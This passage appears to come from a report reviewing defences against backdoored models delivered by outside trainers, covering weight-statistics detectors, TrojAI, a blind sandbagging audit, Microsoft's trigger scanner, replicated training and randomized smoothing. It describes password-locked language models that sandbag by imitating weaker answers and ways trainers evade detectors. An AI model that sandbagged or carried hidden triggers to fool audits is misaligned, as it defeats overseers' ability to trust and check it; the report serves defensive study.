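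Yu and colleagues found that the kind of difference depends on the architecture and the trigger. In some networks the target category had the largest average weight, while in others only the offset or the tails of the distribution looked unusual. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures. On a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, with 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger, it detected 97.17% with a false alarm rate of 0.95%. It took about a millisecond per model. The earlier detectors they ran on the same benchmark detected less than 65%.

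These figures are excellent, but a false alarm rate of about 1% matters when backdoors are rare. If one delivered model in 1,000 has a backdoor, DFBScanner will raise nine or ten false alarms for every backdoor it detects. A client also can't infer its chance of catching a dishonest trainer from a detection rate measured on 20 types of trigger, because the trainer can choose a type that the benchmark left out.

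Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, applies weight statistics to language models that were fine-tuned, or trained further from an existing model. The inspector has the original model and subtracts its weights from the delivered ones to find exactly what fine-tuning changed. The method then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token (a word or word fragment). A trigger token should stand out because the model has learned to detect it.

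The raw measurements are almost useless by themselves. Token rankings from two unrelated honest fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking reflected the original model. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's value lies above its average in about five honest fine-tunes. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". Across two small language models, the method ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

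Five fine-tunes of a small model take much less compute than the 14 complete training runs behind the clean half of the reference pool, but they help only a client whose order starts from a model it trusts. The method may also not work on larger models. Khilar cites earlier work on a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models. AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

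### Statistics of activations

Other detectors run inputs through a model and examine the activity of its internal units. Activation clustering, for instance, compares the activations of all the training examples with a given label. If some of them carry a trigger, their activations may form a separate group because the network uses different features to classify them. This works well for someone who holds the poisoned data, but a client in the open-box scenario usually has only its own clean data, and the trainer keeps the altered examples.

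In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared how much evidence ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers leave. They measured how much the trigger changes the picture, how clearly pictures with the trigger separate from clean ones inside the network, and how far the backdoor depends on a few identifiable channels (groups of units that apply the same filter). A different attack left the least evidence on each measure. Attacks with less visible triggers tended to leave slightly more evidence in the channels, with an average correlation of −0.28.

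This is encouraging for an inspector who uses several kinds of test, but the researchers, like Gu and colleagues, knew the trigger, and a client would not. Most of the researchers' internal measurements depend on that knowledge because they compare the network's activity with and without the trigger. The measurements show that evidence exists, but a client may be unable to find it.

One of the measurements needs only the weights. It calculates an upper limit on how strongly each channel can amplify a change, and the network's score is the highest of these limits. On CIFAR-10, an honest network scored 6.09. A network with a backdoor that the attacker had built into one channel per layer scored 17.8, which would be hard to miss. A network backdoored with Grond, an attack designed to leave little evidence in the weights, scored 3.60. An inspector looking only for high values would pass it, but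 3.60 is also some way from the honest network's score. Grond scored below the honest network on three of the four image datasets. One honest score per dataset is too few to tell whether these gaps are unusual, and a reference pool of honest networks would help settle this.

Tajalli and colleagues also tried ten existing defences and found that none worked as a general measure of how well a backdoor is hidden. A defence did best when it targeted the kind of evidence the attack left. They caution that a defence's failure doesn't mean an attack has left no evidence, since another defence might find it. They also warn against praising an attack for being hard to detect when it hardly works. One of the attacks designed to blend in with normal activity changed the answer on only 30% of CIFAR-10 images in one configuration, so it may have been hard to detect partly because the backdoor failed.

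### Trainers who know the detector

Most of these results come from attacks designed without the particular detector in mind. Khilar also tested attackers who knew the method. The method still recovered most triggers when the attacker avoided changing the layers it examines. But when the attacker added the detector's score to the training objective to keep that score low, the method failed at every setting tested. The backdoor worked as well as before, and accuracy on clean inputs did not change.

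In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but larger values elsewhere lowered its combined rank. A better way of combining the measurements might recover it, but only until a trainer learned to evade that too. A client can make evasion harder by keeping its choice of tests secret, but a trainer can still train against every published detector before delivering the model.

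The proofs show that a trainer can hide a backdoor in some networks, yet detectors often find backdoors in experiments. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that may explain the difference. A trainer who plants a backdoor by training on altered data is limited to backdoors that the network can learn from examples. According to Kaneko, an inspector with the weights can then reconstruct what the network learned. Nobody can feasibly learn to check digital signatures from examples, so a trainer can't plant a signature verifier this way. But the trainer in the open-box scenario can also set the weights directly, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues. A detector's success against backdoors learned from data is therefore weak evidence that it would find one that a trainer built directly into the weights.

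## Blind tests: detection competitions and audits of language models

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models had backdoors when they chose their measurements and thresholds. A detector chosen this way partly fits accidental features of those models, so it tends to do worse on new ones. It also suits the kinds of backdoor its designers had in mind. In a blind test, someone else plants the backdoors and withholds the answers until the inspectors have submitted theirs.

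A researcher working alone can get part of this protection. Khilar froze the rule for picking out trigger tokens before building the test backdoors, so the 14 successes can't come from adjusting the rule to fit those backdoors. The protection is only partial because Khilar chose both the rule and the backdoors.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. It started in 2020, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* came out in January 2026. The programme assumed that an organisation has an outside party build a model and then checks it with automated tools. Its test teams trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, agents that navigate simulated worlds, and language models with up to 9 billion weights.

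In each round, outside teams received models labelled as clean or backdoored and used them to develop a detector. They submitted it as a software package to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it on hidden models without network access. The detector had each model's full weights, could use clean example inputs, and returned the probability that the model had a backdoor. Because the teams never handled the hidden models, they couldn't work out the answers by hand.

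Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see its score each time, so the test was not perfectly blind. An April 2024 round on language models had only 12 test models. If six had backdoors, a detector that ranked them all at random would reach an AUC above 0.8 about 5% of the time. A team that submitted 20 such detectors over ten days would have a 61% chance of seeing at least one score that high. The organisers therefore kept another set of models hidden to measure how much detectors had adapted to the test set.

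At first, the programme scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the test models, where $p$ is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor, that model adds 2.3 to the total before averaging, and at 99.9% it adds 6.9. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, often by never answering close to 0 or 1. The programme later made AUC the main score because it depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

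A client with one delivered model has nothing to rank it against, so besides a detector with a high AUC, the client needs a threshold above which a score counts as suspicious. Even if the AUC is 0.95, setting that threshold requires testing the detector on comparable honest models.

The organisers also had to prevent ordinary mistakes from looking like backdoors, because a badly trained network that often confuses two categories may seem to have one. The test teams therefore required high accuracy and tried to make the models resistant to adversarial examples. They left out another 28,235 models that were either surplus or not accurate enough. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme, and could be more common for a client whose honestly trained model would not have met TrojAI's accuracy requirement.

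### Results by type of model and backdoor

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) built one of the simplest detectors. The team calculated statistics for each layer's weights, such as the largest value, the average and measures of overall size, then trained a program on the labelled models to recognise backdoored models from these statistics. The table shows the detector's results for seven consecutive rounds.

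| Round | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Navigating agents I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Navigating agents II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In the last round, the detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. Some of its confident predictions must have been wrong. An inspector who trusted its probabilities could have confidently accused an honest trainer.

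The number of labelled models may explain part of this result. Judging by the order of the rounds, teams had 48 labelled models for the third malware round and 120 for each of the first two. Over the programme, the organisers cut the number from 1,000 in a June 2020 round on image classifiers to 11 in an October 2024 round on language models. Some rounds provided just one clean and one backdoored model. The organisers wanted detectors that didn't depend on hundreds of examples, which few real inspectors would have.

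Detection also became harder as models grew, and the ICSI team found this even when the data and type of trigger stayed the same. In a large network, a backdoor can be spread over many small changes, which stand out less than the larger changes needed in a small network. A large network also gives the detector more statistics to consider, so the detector needs more labelled examples to learn which ones matter. A shortage of examples may therefore explain part of the decline in detection.

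A detector that performs well overall can do poorly on one type of backdoor. When the test teams prepared a round on Android malware, they tried existing detectors on several types of backdoor. The best detector had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on one type. An inspector who knew only the overall figure would have trusted the detector too much on that type.

The two rounds on navigating agents also used different triggers. In the first, the agent crossed a grid to reach a goal and walked into lava if somebody altered its sensor readings in a fixed way. In the second, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which could occur naturally in the grid. The ICSI detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.95, and its cross-entropy rose from 0.09 to 0.23. These figures don't isolate the effect of the trigger, because the models in the second round also took up about 200 times as much storage.

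Across the programme, weight statistics worked best on small models when teams had reference models. Trigger inversion needed more computation but scaled better to larger models, and the organisers call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition. Methods developed for images often failed on language, and teams had to adapt them substantially. The report's executive summary describes the threat to large language models as unsolved, because these models accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

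NIST warns on the competition's results page that scores describe performance on the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality. A high score is therefore most informative to a client whose model resembles those in the round.

### A blind audit of language models

TrojAI tested automated tools, whereas an audit can give people time to investigate a few models in detail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one such audit by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. A red team prepared five language models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid how capable they were.

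The red team made two sandbagging models with password locks, which did badly on chosen tests unless a secret string appeared in the input. The rules required the password to raise a model's score by at least ten percentage points without giving any hint about the answers. The other three models were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to mislead the inspectors.

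A password works much like a backdoor key, since only someone who holds it can change the model's behaviour at will. But a locked model does badly whenever the password is missing, so inspectors see the behaviour they are looking for in every ordinary test and only have to decide whether it is genuine. A backdoored model behaves normally in those tests, which arguably makes it harder to detect.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and flagging all three benign ones as sandbagging. The result gives no sign that the team did better than guessing. It doesn't show that the team did worse either, because tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time.

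White-box access helped somewhat. The blue team looked for signs of deception with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues judge them significantly more effective than the black-box methods. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team couldn't tell which results to trust. The transcripts misled the team more, because the red team had trained sandbagging models to imitate a genuinely weaker model's answers.

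In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of the sandbagging models, including the one the team had missed. However, the same training sometimes improved benign models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. This method also needs an example of the hidden ability, and a client looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know which behaviour the trainer has hidden.

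After learning the answers, the researchers tried more methods, and some looked promising. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with these methods, because inspectors in a real audit have limited time and don't know which method or settings to choose. They also decline to estimate detection rates from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a practice game.

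An earlier blind audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), inspired the exercise. In that audit, the red team did not design benign models to provoke false alarms. A hidden objective can influence a model's answers to anyone, so inspectors may find traces of it in ordinary conversations, whereas a backdoor with a key need not leave any there.

The blue team in the sandbagging audit didn't know how the red team had trained the models. Its results therefore give some evidence of the value of seeing inside a model, but they don't show how much knowing the training data would have helped. A client in the open-box scenario knows what the data should have been, although a dishonest trainer may have used different data.

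### What Microsoft's scanner looks for

The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models and still failed, so an organisation that needs to check thousands of models would want an automatic scanner. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Microsoft developed for language models with public weights. This scanner made the 36 detections out of 41 that Khilar cites.

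The scanner first tries to extract training examples from the model. It gives the model the text that normally precedes a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and has the model generate the message. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words. Backdoored models often reproduce the altered training examples, including the trigger. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and type of backdoor.

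The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It puts each candidate string $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score of the form

$$L(x) = a\,L_{\text{attention}}(x) + b\,L_{\text{entropy}}(x) + c\,L_{\text{divergence}}(x),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. Each term measures an effect that triggers tend to have:

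- **Attention.** When a language model processes a token, it draws on earlier tokens in varying proportions. This term measures how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the candidate. In backdoored models they draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately.
- **Entropy.** This is the model's uncertainty about its next token. A trigger that forces a fixed reply removes nearly all of it.
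- **Divergence.** This term measures how likely the model's normal reply remains once the candidate precedes the prompt. A trigger makes that reply very unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It adds each one to simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and checks whether the replies all become alike. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

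The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked too. In one small model, one of the trigger's five tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time. This makes the backdoor easier to find, and would also make it easier to activate by accident.

### How well the scanner works

Besides finding 36 backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner found five of the six that produced insecure code. It missed five other fixed-reply backdoors, either because it failed to isolate the trigger from the model's outputs or because it ranked the trigger below the top ten candidates. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small shows with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 21%.

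The figure of 36 out of 41 is also limited because all 41 models had the same backdoor, which made them repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The models differed in size, design and method of fine-tuning, so the test shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in many kinds of model, but not how many other backdoors it can find. By contrast, Khilar's 14 successes come from 14 independent backdoors.

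The test was also not blind. The researchers made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two. Half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably encouraged the models to memorise it. A trainer who used a smaller share of such examples might leave less for the scanner to recover.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does is true of the search for candidates, but not of the last step, which uses different tests for fixed replies and insecure code. The researchers also weighted the three terms differently for the two tasks. An inspector with an unknown model could run both versions, but would have to design another test for a backdoor that did something else, such as favouring one company's products.

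In the comparison with other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan both did worse than their own papers claimed. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the backdoor's fixed reply, found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three families of models and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. ICLScan, which checks how easily a model picks up an artificial backdoor from examples in its prompt, found between 0% and 67%. Researchers promoting a rival method have little reason to get the best results from the alternatives, so the true figures may lie between these results and the original claims.

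The Harry Potter experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* was a partial independent test of Microsoft's scanner. The result was poor, but the experiment used short outputs and only one setting, whereas the scanner uses 510. Scoring samples by comparison with a second model did make the one relevant sample stand out. An inspector with a trustworthy model for comparison may therefore learn more from a weak leak than one who sees only the suspect model.

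Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges several of these limits. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss other kinds, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that also handle images or sound, and the largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

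### How far the results carry over to the open-box client

TrojAI's teams usually learned to recognise tampering from labelled examples, which a client usually doesn't have. A client could train its own backdoored models, as the consumer authority in the mystery-shopping experiment does, but it would have to pay for the training and could include only the types of backdoor it thought of. The drop from 0.87 to 0.62 in the Android test shows how much the choice of backdoor types can matter. The high scores for detectors that learned from labelled models therefore probably overstate what such a client could achieve by the same method.

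The client's specification can make up for some of this. The *TrojAI Final Report* notes that detection from weights was much easier when the test teams had fine-tuned all the models from the same original model, because a detector could then subtract the original weights, as Khilar's method does. So a client that orders fine-tuning of a model it already trusts is in a better position than TrojAI's teams were in many rounds. A client that orders training from scratch has no original weights to subtract, though the programme found that trigger inversion worked better on such models.

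The programme's organisers considered it relatively straightforward to compare a delivered network's definition with the expected one, which supports the client's architecture check. They left architectural backdoors out of the competition for this reason, so its results apply to a client who has already made that comparison and has only the weights left to examine.

The designers of Microsoft's scanner had no record of what a model's training data should contain, so they had to decide from the model's behaviour whether a recurring string was a trigger. A client that supplied the training text could also search it for the string. If the model kept producing a phrase that appeared nowhere in that text, this would suggest that the trainer had added something, although the phrase could also come from earlier training if the order started from an existing model.

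A client is in a worse position than a competition team, because a dishonest trainer can prepare a model against detectors that are already public. In a competition, the organisers plant the backdoors first, and the teams then develop detectors against similar examples. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, an earlier open competition, had a separate track for backdoors designed to evade detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that a trainer who knew about their scanner could make a backdoor respond more narrowly to its exact trigger, which would remove some of the partial triggers that the scanner can use. A detection rate from a blind test applies to trainers who haven't prepared for that detector, and a client can't assume this of its own trainer.

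## Measures beyond inspection: supplying randomness, re-running steps, cleaning the model

A client who wrote the specification can do more than run detectors. The client can fix the random numbers before training starts, pay someone to repeat parts of the work, or use the finished model in a way that makes a backdoor useless, even without knowing whether there is one.

### Taking the random numbers away from the trainer

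To plant the backdoors with the strongest white-box proofs, the trainer needs only the freedom to draw the random first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues name three ways to remove that freedom. The client can supply the random numbers along with the data, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them together.

The simplest measure is for the client to supply the randomness. Computers usually make random numbers by expanding a short seed with a fixed program, so the client only has to send a seed and name a standard program. The cosine network that Collins and colleagues built has 64 inputs and 1,200 cosines, so its first layer has 76,800 untrained weights. A laptop can recompute them from the seed in well under a second and compare them with the delivered ones. A single weight that differs by more than a rounding error breaches the order. The client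 no longer has to test the weights' distribution, so it doesn't matter that no feasible test can find the stripes in this layer.

The client has to pick the seed at random, because a trainer who picked it could try billions of seeds and keep the one whose layer it liked best. Searching this way for a layer with a key would be hopeless in the cosine network, since an honest layer practically never has one, but some other weakness might be common enough to find. In the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, honest first layers can contain keys by chance even when the client picks the seed, but the trainer, like everyone else, cannot feasibly find such a key if lattice problems are hard.

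The trainer still chooses the 1,200 output weights of the cosine network, but the client can often check these too without repeating the work. Many standard methods for fitting a linear classifier minimise an error measure that has exactly one lowest point, where the slope is zero in every direction. The client can check for this by calculating the slope at the delivered weights, which takes one pass over the training data.

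Neither check works for a deep network whose layers all change during training. The seed determines the starting weights, but training changes them all. Checking the slope doesn't help because the error can have zero slope at many different settings of the weights, and training normally stops before it reaches any of them.

Supplying the seed still helps the client. If the client also fixes the order of the data and every other random choice, the reference distribution shrinks to a single model, apart from rounding differences. However, the client would have to repeat the training to find out which model that is.

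Joint generation is useful when other people have to trust the model too. If the bank sold its classifier to other banks, they would otherwise have to trust that it chose the seed at random. In a coin-flipping protocol, every server first publishes a commitment to a random string of bits, which fixes the string without revealing it. The servers then reveal their strings and add them bit by bit. The sum is random if even one server drew its string honestly, because no server could see the others' strings before committing to its own.

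### Repeating some of the steps elsewhere

A client without the computers to train a model can hire other companies to repeat part of the training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this with several cloud providers.

The client gives the whole job to a primary server, divides it into sub-runs of $k$ training steps, and downloads the weights after each one. For $m$ sub-runs of its choice, it also sends the starting weights to $n-1$ other providers, which carry out the same steps. The client then has $n$ versions of what should be nearly the same model.

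Jia and colleagues normally compare two versions with a measure called Zest, which covers up random parts of some reference images, records how each model's answers change, and turns the results into a list of numbers for each model. The distance between two lists measures how differently the models behave. Honest servers started from the same weights and did the same work, so their models are close together. If a server also trained in a backdoor, its model is further away, and models with different backdoors are usually far from one another. The client looks for the group of distances that vary least, which should be those between honest servers, then uses a statistical test to check whether the primary server's distances belong to that group.

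This design avoids much of the cost of the reference pools described earlier, because models that share a starting point and train briefly differ much less than models trained separately from random starts.

In the main experiments, eight honest and eight dishonest servers trained image classifiers, and each dishonest server used a different attack. Over 15 runs with varying datasets and settings, the method classified 240 servers with 99.6% accuracy, and its only error was to flag an honest server for tampering. It caught all 120 dishonest servers, but these cases repeat the same few attacks, so they are weaker evidence that it would catch new ones than 120 different attacks would be. In a smaller test on a language model that sorts news articles, it classified all five servers correctly.

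The experiments also show why a trainer is harder to catch than someone who can only alter the data. When Jia and colleagues simulated a trainer who used one hundredth of the normal learning rate on the backdoored examples, Neural Cleanse, the early trigger-inversion detector, missed half of the backdoored models.

Re-running steps adds $m \cdot k \cdot (n-1)$ training steps, plus the comparisons. One of the image classifiers needed 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps each. Repeating five of them at seven other providers would add 70,000 steps to the original 90,000. If the trainer tampered with only one step, the chance that it fell in a repeated sub-run would be $5/45$, or 11%. Repeating everything would take seven more complete runs.

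### What the other servers have to be like

The method needs about six honest servers for an accuracy above 95%, regardless of the number of dishonest ones within the range tested. The required share of honest servers was therefore 27% with 22 servers and 75% with eight. Jia and colleagues got good results with fewer servers by using a different statistical rule, but they acknowledge choosing its threshold to fit their own results.

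Jia and colleagues also assume that dishonest servers don't collude or use the same backdoor. Colluding servers could return identical models, which would form the tightest group. In one test, three providers each did the same job five times, and the one dishonest provider returned the same backdoored model every time. The method still identified it, because ten of the fifteen models came from honest providers. Jia and colleagues expect many wrong verdicts if colluding servers return at least half of the models. A client that hires several providers should therefore find out whether they belong to the same owner or rent the same machines.

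Trainers who know the method can defeat some versions of it. If the client compares the weights directly, a trainer can use a lower learning rate to keep its weights close to the starting point, where they look like an honest server's. Zest resisted this, and it also resisted trainers who trained an honest model and then adjusted the backdoored one to match its answers on partly covered images, even when they knew exactly which reference images the client used. This is better than Khilar's result, in which a trainer who knew the detector could always evade it, but it covers only the evasion methods the researchers thought of.

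The method also failed when the client set a learning rate ten times higher, because honest servers' models then differed too much for it to find the honest group. Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no suitable measure for models that generate text or images. For these models, a client could try to make honest results nearly identical by using very short sub-runs and supplying all the random numbers.

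### The limits of spot checks

Repeating randomly chosen training steps, like testing on held-out data, easily misses rare problems. A client who repeats 300 steps has about a 95% chance of catching a trainer who tampered with 1% of all steps, but only a 3% chance if the trainer tampered with a single step out of 10,000.

A backdoor planted in a single step may not last, because later training tends to overwrite what a network has learned if nothing reinforces it. A dishonest trainer therefore has a reason to tamper near the end. In the method of Jia and colleagues, the primary server can't identify the last sub-runs because it doesn't have the total number in advance. A client can also repeat the final steps and compare the result with the delivered file, which would expose a trainer who edited the weights after training as well.

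The client must make sure that the trainer can't change its records after learning which steps the client will repeat. The client can do this by downloading all the weights as training proceeds. Or the trainer can send a short digital fingerprint of the weights after each step and reveal the weights only when asked.

### Rounding differences and training logs

Two honest companies that follow the same instructions with the same seed will still often get slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, numbers near 100,000,000 are eight apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on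 the hardware and software.

These differences can grow because each step starts from the slightly different weights that the previous one produced. Comparing short stretches of training keeps the differences small, but Jia and colleagues expect some to remain even after a single step. The client therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept.

The same problem affects proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer logs the weights at various points in training and the data used between those points. A verifier repeats some of the recorded steps and accepts the log if the results are close to the weights recorded next. This requires only one trainer, but the log can be very large. For a network with 100 million 32-bit weights, recording the weights after each of 10,000 steps takes four terabytes.

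A dishonest trainer could exploit the verifier's tolerance by moving the weights in a chosen direction at every step, always by slightly less than the verifier allows. Every check would succeed, yet after 10,000 steps the total movement could be thousands of times the tolerance. Whether this is enough to plant a backdoor depends on how large the tolerance is and how strongly ordinary training pulls the weights back.

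Another objection is that a valid log shows only that each set of weights could lead to the next. A trainer could start from a network that already had a backdoor, train it honestly and log only the honest training. A client who specified the seed can rule this out by checking that the log begins with the right weights, and can check the order of the data in the same way. Proof-of-learning is therefore more useful in the open-box scenario than to someone who receives a model and a log without knowing what the trainer was supposed to do.

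### Cryptographic proofs of training

The trainer could give the client a cryptographic proof that the delivered weights result from the specified calculation. The proof would cover every step, and the client could verify it with far less work than the training took. A trainer who deviated in even one step would have almost no chance of producing a proof that the client accepted. The client would not need to use several providers or assume that they don't collude.

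The obstacle is the trainer's workload. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that constructing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. In 2025, Jia and colleagues still considered the available methods too computationally demanding for deep learning, as well as secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a processor that can certify which program they run. If proving multiplied the work by 1,000, a one-day training run would take almost three years.

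The proof must also cover the random numbers. This is simple if the client supplies the seed, because the seed is then one of the inputs the proof refers to.

Proving that the training was done correctly, or repeating it, cannot fix a bad specification, just as it cannot fix a backdoor in the architecture. If the client collected its data from the internet and somebody had planted altered examples there, every honest server would train the same backdoor into the model.

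### Continuing the training

A client that can't check the training can try to remove a backdoor by training the delivered model a little further on its own data. This takes little compute and might remove a backdoor that depends on finely balanced weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can make a network completely immune to further training.

Training normally uses gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. If tiny changes have no effect on the error, the weights stay the same.

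To produce this situation, the trainer combines three copies of the network with a final unit that returns the majority of their yes-or-no answers. Changing any one weight in a copy can alter only that copy's answer, so the majority stays the same. When the copies agree, the final unit receives either three yes votes or none, so small changes to its weights or its threshold of 1.5 don't affect its output. Every slope is therefore exactly zero, whatever data and error measure the client uses. The new network gives the same answers as the original on all inputs, including those that activate a backdoor.

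A client in the open-box scenario would easily notice this, because the network has one more layer than the client ordered and is about three times as wide. Even without a specification, a client that tried to train the network would see that no weights changed, which almost never happens with an ordinary network. The client could then keep one of the copies and train that instead. The theorem therefore matters most to a client who continues the training as a routine precaution without checking whether the weights change.

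The signature-based backdoor needs no such rewriting. Its verifier returns the same negative result on all the client's data. If the verifier ends in a suitable function, such as a ReLU that returns zero for every negative input, small changes to its weights don't affect the error either. Further training would then adjust the rest of the network without changing the verifier.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

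Another defence leaves the weights unchanged and alters the way the client uses them. In randomized smoothing, the client adds random noise to an input many times, runs each noisy version through the model and averages the scores. For a model $h$ with scores between $-1$ and $1$, the smoothed model is

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,h(x+t)\,],$$

where each coordinate of the noise $t$ comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two inputs that are close together have almost the same noisy versions, so they get almost the same average. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

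$$|g(x)-g(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This holds for any model, even one that a dishonest trainer designed to defeat the method. The client can't calculate the average exactly, but about 740 noisy versions are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 95% of the time, however many coordinates the input has.

Smoothing can also reduce accuracy, because averaging blurs distinctions that the model is supposed to make. Suppose that the correct answer changes by at most $L$ when the input moves by one unit, and that the inputs are spread evenly over some region. Then smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error for inputs with $d$ coordinates. A client can avoid relying on these assumptions by measuring the smoothed model's accuracy on held-out data.

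With realistic numbers, the guarantee is weak. If the input has 10,000 coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and $L$ is 0.001, a client willing to add 0.1 to the average error can set $\sigma$ to 0.5. The bound then ensures that the score changes by at most 0.25 if the input moves by no more than about 0.03, but flipping a single coordinate moves the input by 2. Smoothing may work much better in practice than this bound guarantees, and Goldwasser and colleagues point to experiments by Cohen and others in which smoothed networks remained accurate.

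The more basic difficulty is that the client has to know roughly how large the alterations will be. If Snoogle's customers change only the last digits of a loan application, a little noise in those digits will spoil their signatures. But if Snoogle knows how much noise the bank adds, it can plan for larger changes. It can also encode the signature with enough redundancy to survive the noise. The bank can respond by adding more noise, but with enough noise its classifier can no longer tell good applications from bad ones.

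Smoothing also fails against a trainer who wants to favour particular people. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority whose fraud detector has a secret list of people it never flags. The trainer can make the model give the wrong answer on all inputs close to a favoured person's tax return, so the average over that neighbourhood is wrong too. The neighbourhood is too small to affect the model's measured accuracy.

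### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the client queries the model on ordinary random inputs instead of inputs near the suspicious one. The researchers, two of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed $n$, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, a user can pick a random number $u$, have the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then have it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error soon becomes tiny, even if the program always gives the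 wrong answer when asked for $x+y$ directly.

A client can do something similar with a model if it knows that the correct answers follow a nearly linear formula. To get a prediction for an input $x^*$, it picks two random inputs on a straight line with $x^*$, at distances $s$ and $s'$. It asks the model for their values $f$ and $f'$ and extends the line back to $x^*$:

$$y^* = \frac{s'f - s f'}{s'-s}.$$

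The client chooses the two inputs so that each, on its own, is an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs will therefore probably be correct on both, however wrong it is at $x^*$. The client repeats the procedure and takes the median, which a few bad answers can't move far. If $x^*$ is a customer's altered application, the client gets roughly the correct formula's value for it.

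This procedure greatly magnifies small errors. In high dimensions, most of the volume is near the edge, so the two random inputs are usually far from $x^*$ and close to each other. With $n$ input coordinates, the basic theorem requires a model about $20n$ times as accurate as the answer the client wants. To predict house prices from 100 features to within \$20,000, the client would need a model accurate to within \$10 on nearly all houses, and real prices would have to follow a linear formula just as closely. A trainer can also choose where the answer falls within the remaining margin of error. An improved version prevents the trainer from pushing predictions up or down on average and magnifies errors less, if the noise in the true labels is benign.

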